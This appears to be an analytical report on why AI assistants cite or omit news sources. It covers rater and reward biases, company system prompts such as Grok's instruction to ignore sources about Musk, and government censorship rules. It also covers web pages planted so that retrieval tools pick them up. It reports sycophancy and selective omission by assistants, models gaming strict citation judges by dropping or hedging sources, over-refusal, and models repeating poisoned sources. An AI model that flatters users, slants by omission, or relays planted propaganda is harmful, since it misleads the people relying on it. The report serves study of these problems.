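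Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they are more likely to hold the belief behind the question. If they are right, votes from sites like Search Arena, which collects ratings this way, would be riskier training material than ratings by strangers.

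There is much less evidence that agreement with the user affects which sources an assistant picks. Minici and colleagues found that telling models the reader's politics had no significant effect. In Dai and colleagues' test, the wording of questions did sway citations, but this may only be because the wording matched one side's article better.

An assistant could also agree with its user through the facts it chooses. Someone who asks why Harwick should never have let a private company run its water might be told about the fine and the late siren but not the new valve. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief, and they note that selective framing makes such agreement hard to detect. A developer who penalises open agreement could therefore end up with an assistant that agrees by omission. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns more generally that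 correcting one flaw in a reward model can redirect training towards others.

### Models as raters

Models that stand in for human raters have their own biases, some of which resemble news values. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that models preferred answers labelled as dating from 2025 over those labelled as dating from 1950. They also preferred answers attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to an ordinary person, another language model and an unknown author. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same preferences in later tests, and the models rarely mentioned the labels when explaining their ratings.

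A preference for recent and expert material looks much like the value newsrooms place on timeliness and authority. It's often sensible, since a 1950 answer about water safety is probably out of date. Neither study trained an assistant on these ratings, so their effect on its answers is a prediction.

Other pressures from automated raters have no obvious equivalent in a newsroom. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as judges of whether citations were relevant and supported the claims beside them. All eight were too strict about relevance, passing between 43% and 72% of citations when the correct figure was 79%. They also wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support the claim.

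Such errors could teach an assistant to cite less. Suppose an answer earns a reward only if every citation passes, and the judge rejects 47% of good citations at random. An answer with one good citation has a 53% chance of the reward, while an answer with three has a 15% chance. Training would then favor answers that drop two of the three sources, or that hedge their claims until they hardly need any. A reporter could point out such errors to an editor, but a model in training has no way to contest the judge's decisions.

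### A verdict on each bias

In the table, "shown" means an experiment produced the bias by changing the training or by selecting answers with a reward model. "Plausible" means there is evidence of the pressure or the bias, but nobody has connected them. "Unsupported" means the evidence is missing or points the other way.

| Newsroom bias | Training pressure that might reproduce it | Evidence | Verdict |
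|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring bad news | Pretraining on coverage that over-reports it | An early ChatGPT kept negative details when it shortened stories, but nobody has varied the training data | Plausible |
| Following the home government's line | Pretraining on state-scripted news | Waight and colleagues produced it with 6,400 articles | Shown |
| Relying on familiar or official sources | Preferred answers often come from the same sources | Song and colleagues produced it with invented shops; Khan and colleagues found that later training matters but not why | Shown for shops, plausible for news |
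| Political slant | Lopsided documents and reward scores | Ceron and colleagues and Fulay and colleagues found a left slant; Elle's results are harder to classify | Plausible for opinions, unsupported for the choice of facts |
| Neglecting missing people who aren't white | Pretraining on unequal coverage | Most models in Long and colleagues' experiment chose Black people more often when the cases stated race | Unsupported |
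| Chasing clicks with alarming stories | Users' votes | Yang found that length won votes and didn't test negativity | Unsupported |
| Leaning towards the audience's views | Raters who reward agreement | Shapira and colleagues produced it on factual questions; Minici and colleagues found no effect on the choice of outlets | Shown for claims, unsupported for outlets |
| Favouring what is new | Model raters that prefer recent dates | *The Silent Judge* and *The Judge Who Never Admits* found the preference in raters only | Plausible |
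| None: writing at greater length | Raters who prefer longer answers | *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that training on such choices lengthens answers | Shown |
| None: citing too little or hedging too much | Model raters that reject good citations | *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* measured the errors but not their effect on training | Plausible |

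## Company instructions, publisher contracts and government demands

Besides training an assistant, a developer can shape what it leaves out by setting rules in the system prompt, signing contracts that determine which articles the search tool can open, or obeying a government. Any of these could remove the operator's old fine from an answer about Harwick. The developer might instruct the assistant not to mention past penalties, the only newspaper that reported the fine might block the assistant's crawler, or a law might forbid the subject. The user gets the same incomplete answer in each case, but a different party is responsible.

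### How a newsroom's policy spreads

In *Social Control in the Newsroom* (1955), the sociologist and former reporter Warren Breed studied how newspaper owners get journalists to follow their wishes. Breed interviewed about 120 journalists, mostly at medium-sized papers in the north-eastern United States. Every paper had a policy, by which Breed meant a fairly consistent slant, but nobody explained it to new reporters, because an owner could hardly order slanted news openly without breaching the profession's ethics. Reporters learned the policy by reading their own paper, seeing what editors cut from their copy and listening to gossip about the executives.

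Most reporters went along with policy, less because they feared dismissal than because they respected senior colleagues, wanted promotion and liked the work. They also had some room to resist. Policy was often vague, and a reporter who knew a story better than the executives did could decide whom to interview and which details to stress.

An assistant can also follow a policy that nobody wrote down, as Breed's reporters learned to do over months. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked xAI's Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Before answering, Grok searched the social network X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, who controls xAI. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI later explained that the model had identified xAI as its maker and looked for the company's or Musk's views to align itself with them. The company then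 changed the prompt.

### What the published rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI have put much of their policy in writing, which Breed's publishers avoided doing. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to rely on reliable sources for factual questions and stress the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where people disagree, the assistant should give each significant view space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This avoids the false balance of the old climate coverage, but acceptance and evidence can conflict, as when half the public believes something that the evidence contradicts. OpenAI also doesn't list which outlets count as reliable, so the model's learned preferences can influence which ones it uses.

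OpenAI also forbids the assistant to steer users through selective emphasis or omission, or to avoid a topic only because it is controversial. In one example, a user asks about the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI marks two responses as violations: a refusal, and an answer that covers the square's monuments and celebrations but omits the 1989 massacre, even if everything in it is accurate.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets similar defaults. On political questions, Claude should lean towards giving balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also cover the facts comprehensively and not volunteer political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public don't.

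The companies give different reasons. OpenAI writes that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and accepts that the assistant may therefore stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong. Anthropic points out that Claude's decisions are more like policies than individual choices because so many people send it similar messages, and it wants Claude to help people think well for themselves. Anthropic's reason is more convincing for news. An assistant can't pick six facts out of forty without shaping what the reader thinks, but a company can reasonably worry about repeating one slant to millions of people.

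System prompts can be more specific. Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps, and versions from 2025 stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 presidential election, with an instruction to mention this only when relevant. Few people would object to this addition, which the company made by hand because the model's training text might not have covered the election result properly.

Businesses that build products on these models can override the defaults. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic lets businesses turn off balanced perspectives, such as for debate practice, and have Claude decline certain questions. It doesn't let them have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A water company could therefore run a Claude-based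 help service that won't discuss the company's fines, but couldn't have it deny them.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise for ChatGPT itself in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. OpenAI admits in the same post that its models don't fully follow the rules yet, partly because the rules usually describe behaviour it hopes to reach within about three months.

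### Three changes to Grok

The clearest case of an instruction changing what an assistant could cite dates from February 2025, when users of X noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. The Decoder (2025) reports that he called it "obviously not in line with our values" and that xAI reversed it after complaints. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the change briefly kept Grok from naming either man as a prominent spreader of misinformation.

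The instruction selected sources by their conclusions about Musk, however careful or careless the reporting was. It would have excluded even a careful fact-check of his claims.

In May, Grok spent several hours bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This change was much easier to notice because it added material instead of removing it. Users who ask about baseball will notice an answer about South Africa, but they can't see that the assistant has skipped a source.

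The evidence from July is weaker. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and that users then complained of a move to the right. But the complaints were about individual answers, and Musk had announced other improvements to Grok a few days earlier, so the new instructions may not have been the cause.

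Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but the instruction had little effect. February's ban on one kind of source seems to have worked immediately. If that difference is general, a company can introduce bias into an assistant with a single line of instructions more easily than it can remove it.

### What the search tool can open

Contracts and crawler blocks take effect earlier, by changing which articles the model receives. OpenAI announced a licence with the Associated Press in 2023 and later announced others with publishers including Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, News Corp and *The Guardian*. A licence may cover training, the display of extracts in answers, or both, and the companies keep most of the terms secret.

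Publishers that don't want AI companies crawling their sites usually say so in robots.txt, a file that lists unwanted crawlers, but this is only a request and a crawler can ignore it. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and for search, so a newspaper can opt its articles out of future training and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. If a paywall limits the search tool to the headline and opening paragraphs of a story about Harwick, and the fine comes in the eighth paragraph, the assistant can cite the newspaper and still miss the fine.

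Access and preference both affect citations:

share of answers citing an outlet = share in which the search returns it × share of those in which the assistant cites it

Suppose the search returns Harwick's local paper for 20 of 100 questions and the assistant cites it half the time, in 10 answers. If a licence makes the paper appear for 60 questions, the assistant cites it 30 times, which is still half the time. If the paper still appears for only 20 questions, but the company has the assistant cite it every time because it is a partner, it is cited 20 times. Counting only citations would make the first, harmless change look like the bigger favour.

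The best-known measurement of which publishers AI assistants cite comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which put 100 news questions to four AI products for a January 2026 report. ChatGPT used *The Guardian* as a source in nearly six of every ten answers. It never cited the BBC, probably because the BBC blocks OpenAI's crawlers. *The Guardian* may be cited so often because of its licence, but it also has no paywall and publishes a great deal, and the study didn't separate these causes.

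Other evidence suggests that publishers can be cited prominently without a licence. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited Reuters nearly twice as often as the Associated Press, although OpenAI had announced a deal with the Associated Press and not with Reuters. (It may have had an unannounced deal with Reuters.) The Tow Center found that chatbots also miscited publishers with licensing deals, so a licence doesn't guarantee accurate credit.

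Blocking AI crawlers can hurt a publisher. Zhao and Berman, in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, compared changes in traffic at publishers that blocked the crawlers with changes at those that didn't. Large publishers that blocked them lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visitors relative to the others. Part of the 23% is the lost visits from the bots themselves. The 14% is harder to explain, because assistants sent news sites few of their visitors in these years. The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without blocking, which may not hold if publishers already in trouble were more likely to block. It also measures visits, so it can't show whether assistants stopped citing the publishers that blocked crawlers.

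Blocks may also lower the quality of the sources an assistant can still read. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found that 60% of reputable news sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. If every such request covered the assistant's search crawler, and the crawler obeyed, then out of 100 sites of each kind the assistant could read 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites. If it chose among these at random, about 69% of its sources would be misinformation sites. The real effect must be smaller, since many sites block only training crawlers and search engines rank reputable sites higher. Still, an assistant would have to favor reputable sites to offset the blocks.

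### Answers under Chinese rules

China's interim measures of August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. CEIAS, an institute for Asian studies, counts 611 services and 306 apps that had registered by November 2025. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies keep one list of questions their model should refuse and another of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second.

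*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model every question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no foreign model refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Rates of complete inaccuracy differed less clearly between Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at 8%, within the foreign models' range of 6% to 10%.

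Censored training text could explain part of the gap, since the Chinese web has little on subjects that censors remove. If it were the main cause, though, the language of the question should matter most, and Pan and Xu found larger differences between Chinese and foreign models than between Chinese and English questions. The gap was also smaller on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only one of the Chinese models released before the 2023 measures, had the lowest refusal rate among them. One early model is weak evidence that regulation caused the refusals, and Pan and Xu warn that their comparison doesn't prove it.

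In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented places. General caution can't explain that difference. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. They may have refused more of the requests set in China because organising a petition in Beijing is riskier for the user.

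The pattern resembles what Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013, that censors on Chinese social media tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for the government and 41.7% of requests merely to express opposition to it. The second figure is still far higher than the theory predicts. Three of the four models could tell the two kinds of request apart, correctly labelling 95% of the purely critical ones as not mobilising anyone, so developers may simply find it safer to block too much.

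All of these were requests for help, so they show where an assistant's limits are better than they show how it handles questions about the news, where omissions matter more than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audits DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 646 sensitive topics. Sometimes the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". In other cases, sensitive material appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, which is about as close as researchers have come to seeing what an assistant leaves out.

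Refusal rates alone can mislead, partly because they depend on the subjects tested. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) puts DeepSeek's refusal rate at 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, far below Pan and Xu's 36%, because it covered a much wider range of subjects. The refusals clustered on topics such as free speech in China. Refusal counts also miss evasion. In Liu's test, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests in Chinese were evasions, such as pointing to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

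A refusal can also come from general caution about politics rather than censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help with influence campaigns, compares how often models comply when given harmless claims and when given claims critical of China that appear in mainstream reporting. Ten of 19 models treated the two similarly, with compliance falling by less than 10 percentage points for the critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%), so its refusals came from caution about politics in general. For the two Chinese labs, censorship accounted for part of what looked like poor judgement about harm.

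### American purchases and European bans

The United States has so far made its demands through federal purchasing. Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order acknowledges that government should hesitate to regulate AI models on the private market (Federal Register, 2025). The Associated Press, in The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), called this the first explicit American attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI, and the headline described the order as encouraging companies to censor their chatbots. National security systems can get exceptions, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

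A White House memo in December 2025 turned the principles into contract terms. Government Executive (2025) reports that models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and that agencies must try to amend existing contracts. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists the minimum that vendors must supply, including an acceptable use policy, model documentation and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies can also ask about training and evaluations. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions to buyers in May.

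Nobody seems to have tested the order's effect on answers. The companies' neutrality policies don't prove that it had an effect, because Anthropic had been rewarding Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. The order mentions a model that said a user shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes nearly the same question, whether misgendering someone would be acceptable in that case, and gives "Yes" as the right answer. But the example had been notorious since 2024, so the overlap doesn't show that OpenAI was following the order. In May 2026, after the deadline, three of the four models in Wilde and colleagues' test still leaned left when they failed to be neutral. Those were ordinary commercial versions, and a company could supply agencies with a different one.

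In March 2022 the European Union prohibited companies from broadcasting the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik or helping others to do so, and it has since added more outlets. The European Commission told search engines to remove them from results, which would also keep them out of assistants that depend on those results. It's less clear whether an assistant that summarises an RT article it found elsewhere is helping to broadcast it. Russian state sources still appear in some assistants' answers.

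### Where editorial policy ends

Selecting information requires rules, and favouring court records over rumours is ordinary editing. People disagree about which other criteria are acceptable, who should know about them and what someone who objects can do.

| Rule | Who can read it | What it selects by | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default of objectivity | Anyone | Evidence and acceptance | Use another assistant |
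| A business's private instruction | The business | Whatever the business wants | Use another assistant, if they notice |
| Grok's instruction of February 2025 | Anyone who looked | A conclusion about two men | Complain publicly, which worked |
| China's measures | Anyone, but not the companies' question lists | Risk to the state | Very little |
| The US order | Anyone | Neutrality, as agencies judge it | Sell to or buy from the private market |
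| The EU's ban on RT | Anyone | The outlet | Sue, as RT France did without success |

Swapping the people involved is a fair test of the first point. A rule that requires two sources for any accusation would protect Musk and his critics equally. The February instruction fails the test because it protected two named men from accurate reporting as well as false reporting. The European ban is harder to classify. It covers an outlet's accurate articles as well as its false ones. A newspaper that refuses to use an unreliable news agency also excludes the agency's accurate articles, but its decision doesn't bind its competitors.

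Anthropic suggests another test in its guidance on manipulation. It is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling a person how it was trying to influence them. Companies could apply this test to their own rules, and xAI's quick retreat in February suggests its instruction would have failed it.

Disclosure helped in that case because a few users read the prompt. Most people will never read OpenAI's rules, which run to tens of thousands of words, but they can benefit when others do. OpenAI argues that public rules let people tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or intended. This argument holds only to the extent that the public rules are complete. A commenter on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the *Model Spec* urged OpenAI to confirm officially that the public version was the full one. OpenAI later wrote that the public version doesn't include every internal policy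 distinction.

The companies also differ on secret instructions. Claude may keep a system prompt confidential but must not deny having one, so a user who asks at least learns to be careful. OpenAI considers it worse for its models to reveal an explicitly confidential instruction than to lie about it, though it expects them to face that choice very rarely. OpenAI promises to be open when local law significantly changes how its models behave, but it allows legal compliance to override its usual limits on local versions. A user might therefore learn that ChatGPT avoids a subject in their country, but not what it would otherwise have told them.

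The American memo goes further and treats disclosure as a remedy. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, developers may not intentionally encode political judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily access them. An openly conservative or socialist assistant could be acceptable on those terms, much as an openly partisan newspaper is. But people in Harwick wouldn't learn about the fine from a notice that an assistant omits penalties against water companies; they would only know to look elsewhere.

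Knowing an assistant's rules helps users only if they can switch to another assistant. An American who dislikes Grok's rules can use Claude instead. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023 and requires the registered alternatives to follow the same measures, so a user in Beijing can read the rules in full but has no lawful assistant that works without them.

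## Material published in order to be picked up by assistants

Someone can affect an assistant's answers by publishing pages that its search tool is likely to return. This requires no influence over the company that runs the assistant, whereas system prompts, contracts and laws all work through that company. Public relations departments have long influenced newspapers in much the same way.

In *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), the communication scholar Oscar Gandy coined the term "information subsidy" for ready-made material that an interested party makes easy to obtain so that a gatekeeper will use it. Suppose a reporter has three hours to write about the chlorine leak in Harwick. The water company's press release contains eight facts, including the apology and the all-clear, and the reporter can turn it into a story in 20 minutes. The earlier fine is in a regulator's archive and would take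 a day to find. The story may well omit the fine, because the company has made some facts easier to report than others. In 2008 Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin estimated that 19% of the stories they sampled from British national newspapers came wholly or mainly from public relations material.

An assistant has less time pressure than a reporter and can read a court record as easily as a press release once it has both. But it reads only what its search tool can open and ranks highly, so a free page that directly answers the user's question has an advantage over a paywalled investigation.

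FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, uses this reasoning to explain why state-aligned media are overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. Such outlets publish a lot, and AI systems favour material that is abundant, easy to open and often cited. The range of subjects an outlet covers may matter too. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's mostly cover Ukraine. An assistant answering a question about an African election may therefore find a Russian state article and no Ukrainian one.

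### Questions that few pages answer

Planted material has more influence when there is less other material on the same question. Suppose the water company publishes five pages about the leak, alongside the 200 news articles. If a search tool picked ten of the 205 at random, about 22% of searches would return at least one of the company's pages. But if a user asks who inspected the valve, and only three other pages mention it, a list of ten results has room for all eight pages, including the company's five. Repetition could make this worse, since the models in Schuster's experiment gave weight to a claim that appeared twice even when both copies came from the same person.

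Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd called such gaps "data voids" in their work on search engines. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse.

A void can also concern the publisher rather than the event. Tech Policy Press' *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein* describes a test of an AI search tool on a German institute that denies climate science. The tool described the institute as a lobby organisation that spreads misinformation when given its German name, but not when given its English name. The institute had a Wikipedia page in German but not in English, which plausibly explains the difference, though one example can't prove it.

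### Imitation local newspapers

Political groups were running websites that imitate local newspapers before chatbots became popular. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 such sites, with names like the *Milwaukee Metro Times*, that mixed items about local sports teams with stories slanted to help Democrats. Columbia Journalism Review associates the practice more with conservative groups, such as the Metric Media network, but notes that it has spread across the political spectrum. Journalists call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler in minced beef. Columbia Journalism Review examined one, the *Morning Mirror*, that didn't appear to have any audience on social media. The lack of an audience used to limit the harm such a site could do, but an assistant can pass its articles on to people who would never have visited it.

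Before the 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite such material. Its analysts published the results in Politico Magazine on 25 September as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site styled as local news, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

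The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. Copilot and Perplexity were at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7% and Meta AI at 37.5%. If each chatbot gave 24 answers, which fits all the percentages, ChatGPT cited such sites in 17, Copilot in 13 and Grok in 7. The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot could easily be due to chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Grok probably isn't.

NewsGuard built the prompts around 12 sites it already knew, so the 48.2% is not an estimate of how often election answers in general cite such sites. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period. If they published three times as much on the subjects of the prompts, the ratio may reflect that difference in volume rather than any political bias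 in the chatbots.

NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so a finding that chatbots don't warn their users helps advertise the product. That is a reason to want an independent repeat of the audit, and NPR's reporters soon found something similar. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

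Ten sites, part of a larger group of 37, each promote a single Democrat in a close race. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR counted 19 responses citing the ten-site network, about half of those it collected. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so other search-based assistants can avoid this too. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and at least one of the promoted candidates said she didn't know who was behind them.

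### Chatbots against foreign falsehoods

Chatbots had done well in another test that NewsGuard helped run, published a month before the election audit. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

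An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, included accurate analysis and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the claim about the monastery. NPR counted the rest of the answers as muddled or failed. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

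NPR compared chatbots with search engines by how often each showed the user nothing that challenged the falsehood. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, search engines failed more often than the chatbots.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers. Google objected that such queries are rare, which matters for estimating how often users see propaganda, but much less for comparing products that all received the same questions.

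Larger tests support the favorable finding about chatbots. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in response to general questions about Ukraine. When the models give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier researchers overstated the problem mainly because they asked too few models too few questions.

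The worst recent figures on a single outlet come from *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine of the British think tank Demos. It examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation that presents itself as a human rights group and was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products, and turned them into prompts in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Reporters Without Borders found that other sanctioned Russian outlets also appear in assistants' answers, in an investigation summarised in OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions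 on Russian State Media* (2026).

Of the 3,000 responses, 16.6% served the foundation's purpose by endorsing its claims, repeating them uncritically or treating them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were old by then. OpenAI replied that its model had been retired and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. The results are therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT users see, but they apply to the kind of cheap models that other businesses build into their products.

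### Does sparse coverage explain the citations?

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. The network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that mostly republish other people's material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier warning from the American Sunlight Project that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. People began to use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models absorb or retrieve them.

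Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that grooming was the reason. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting claims that chatbots had flagged as false. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, nearly all of them from Copilot.

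The citations clustered on narrow questions. Five prompts about very specific claims from Pravda stories produced 20 of the 34 citations, and five of NewsGuard's own prompts produced the other 14. Three prompts on widely debunked falsehoods produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the Pravda network when they can find little else, and that manipulation isn't the main cause.

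The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow. Someone who invents a story about a secret laboratory also creates the data void, because no reputable outlet has written about a laboratory that doesn't exist. Citations would then cluster on narrow questions whether the story was written for chatbots, search engines or people. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that voids can be artificial. An assistant may pick up a page because coverage is sparse, even if the publisher put it there for assistants to find.

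International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* mentions leaked documents, obtained by Bloomberg, in which a Kremlin-linked unit detailed the creation of 200,000 German web pages meant to influence AI sources. If genuine, the documents are much better evidence of intent than anything in a chatbot's answers. Demos inferred intent partly from how the foundation had set up its sites. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 98% of the audited pages gave AI crawlers unlimited access to their text. But only 9% of misinformation sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn's study asked any AI crawler to stay away, so open access is normal for such sites. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing review of the report, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but does not accept that Russia designed the sites for AI models.

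Sparse coverage doesn't explain every citation. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the 300 responses, and only two links led to the Pravda network. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for those demanding evidence for a pro-Russian view. Questions on peace talks drew twice as many such sources as questions on refugees, although newspapers cover peace talks heavily. Some of those citations may be appropriate, since Russia is a party to the talks and an answer needs a source for Russia's position.

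The most direct test, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), used topics chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers.

| Test | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims spread by the Pravda network, some obscure and some widely debunked | 5% of responses supported the claim |
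| Miller and colleagues | Claims from one sanctioned site | 16.6% served the site's purpose |
| NPR | Recent state-backed falsehoods that NewsGuard had fact-checked | About 25% muddled or failed |
| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |

The tests used different models and definitions, so the order of the middle rows means little. But the contrast with the last row is too large to dismiss, especially as GDI tested a recent Claude model. GDI didn't ask the same models about well-covered subjects, so its test doesn't show how much of the 70% was due to the data void.

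### False claims and undisclosed interests

NPR's test suggests that chatbots resist planted material, while the election audit suggests that they're easily fooled. The two tests measured different abilities. The choice of chatbots can't explain the conflicting results, because six of the seven in the election audit were also in NPR's test.

NPR tested whether chatbots reject a known falsehood. An assistant can search for reports that contradict the claim that Ukraine shelled its own monastery, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the test. The election audit measured whether chatbots recognise an undisclosed interest behind a text that may be entirely accurate. Nothing contradicts a correct summary of McCann's voting record. McCann may have had the most detailed published plan in the race, partly because somebody had paid to publish so much about it.

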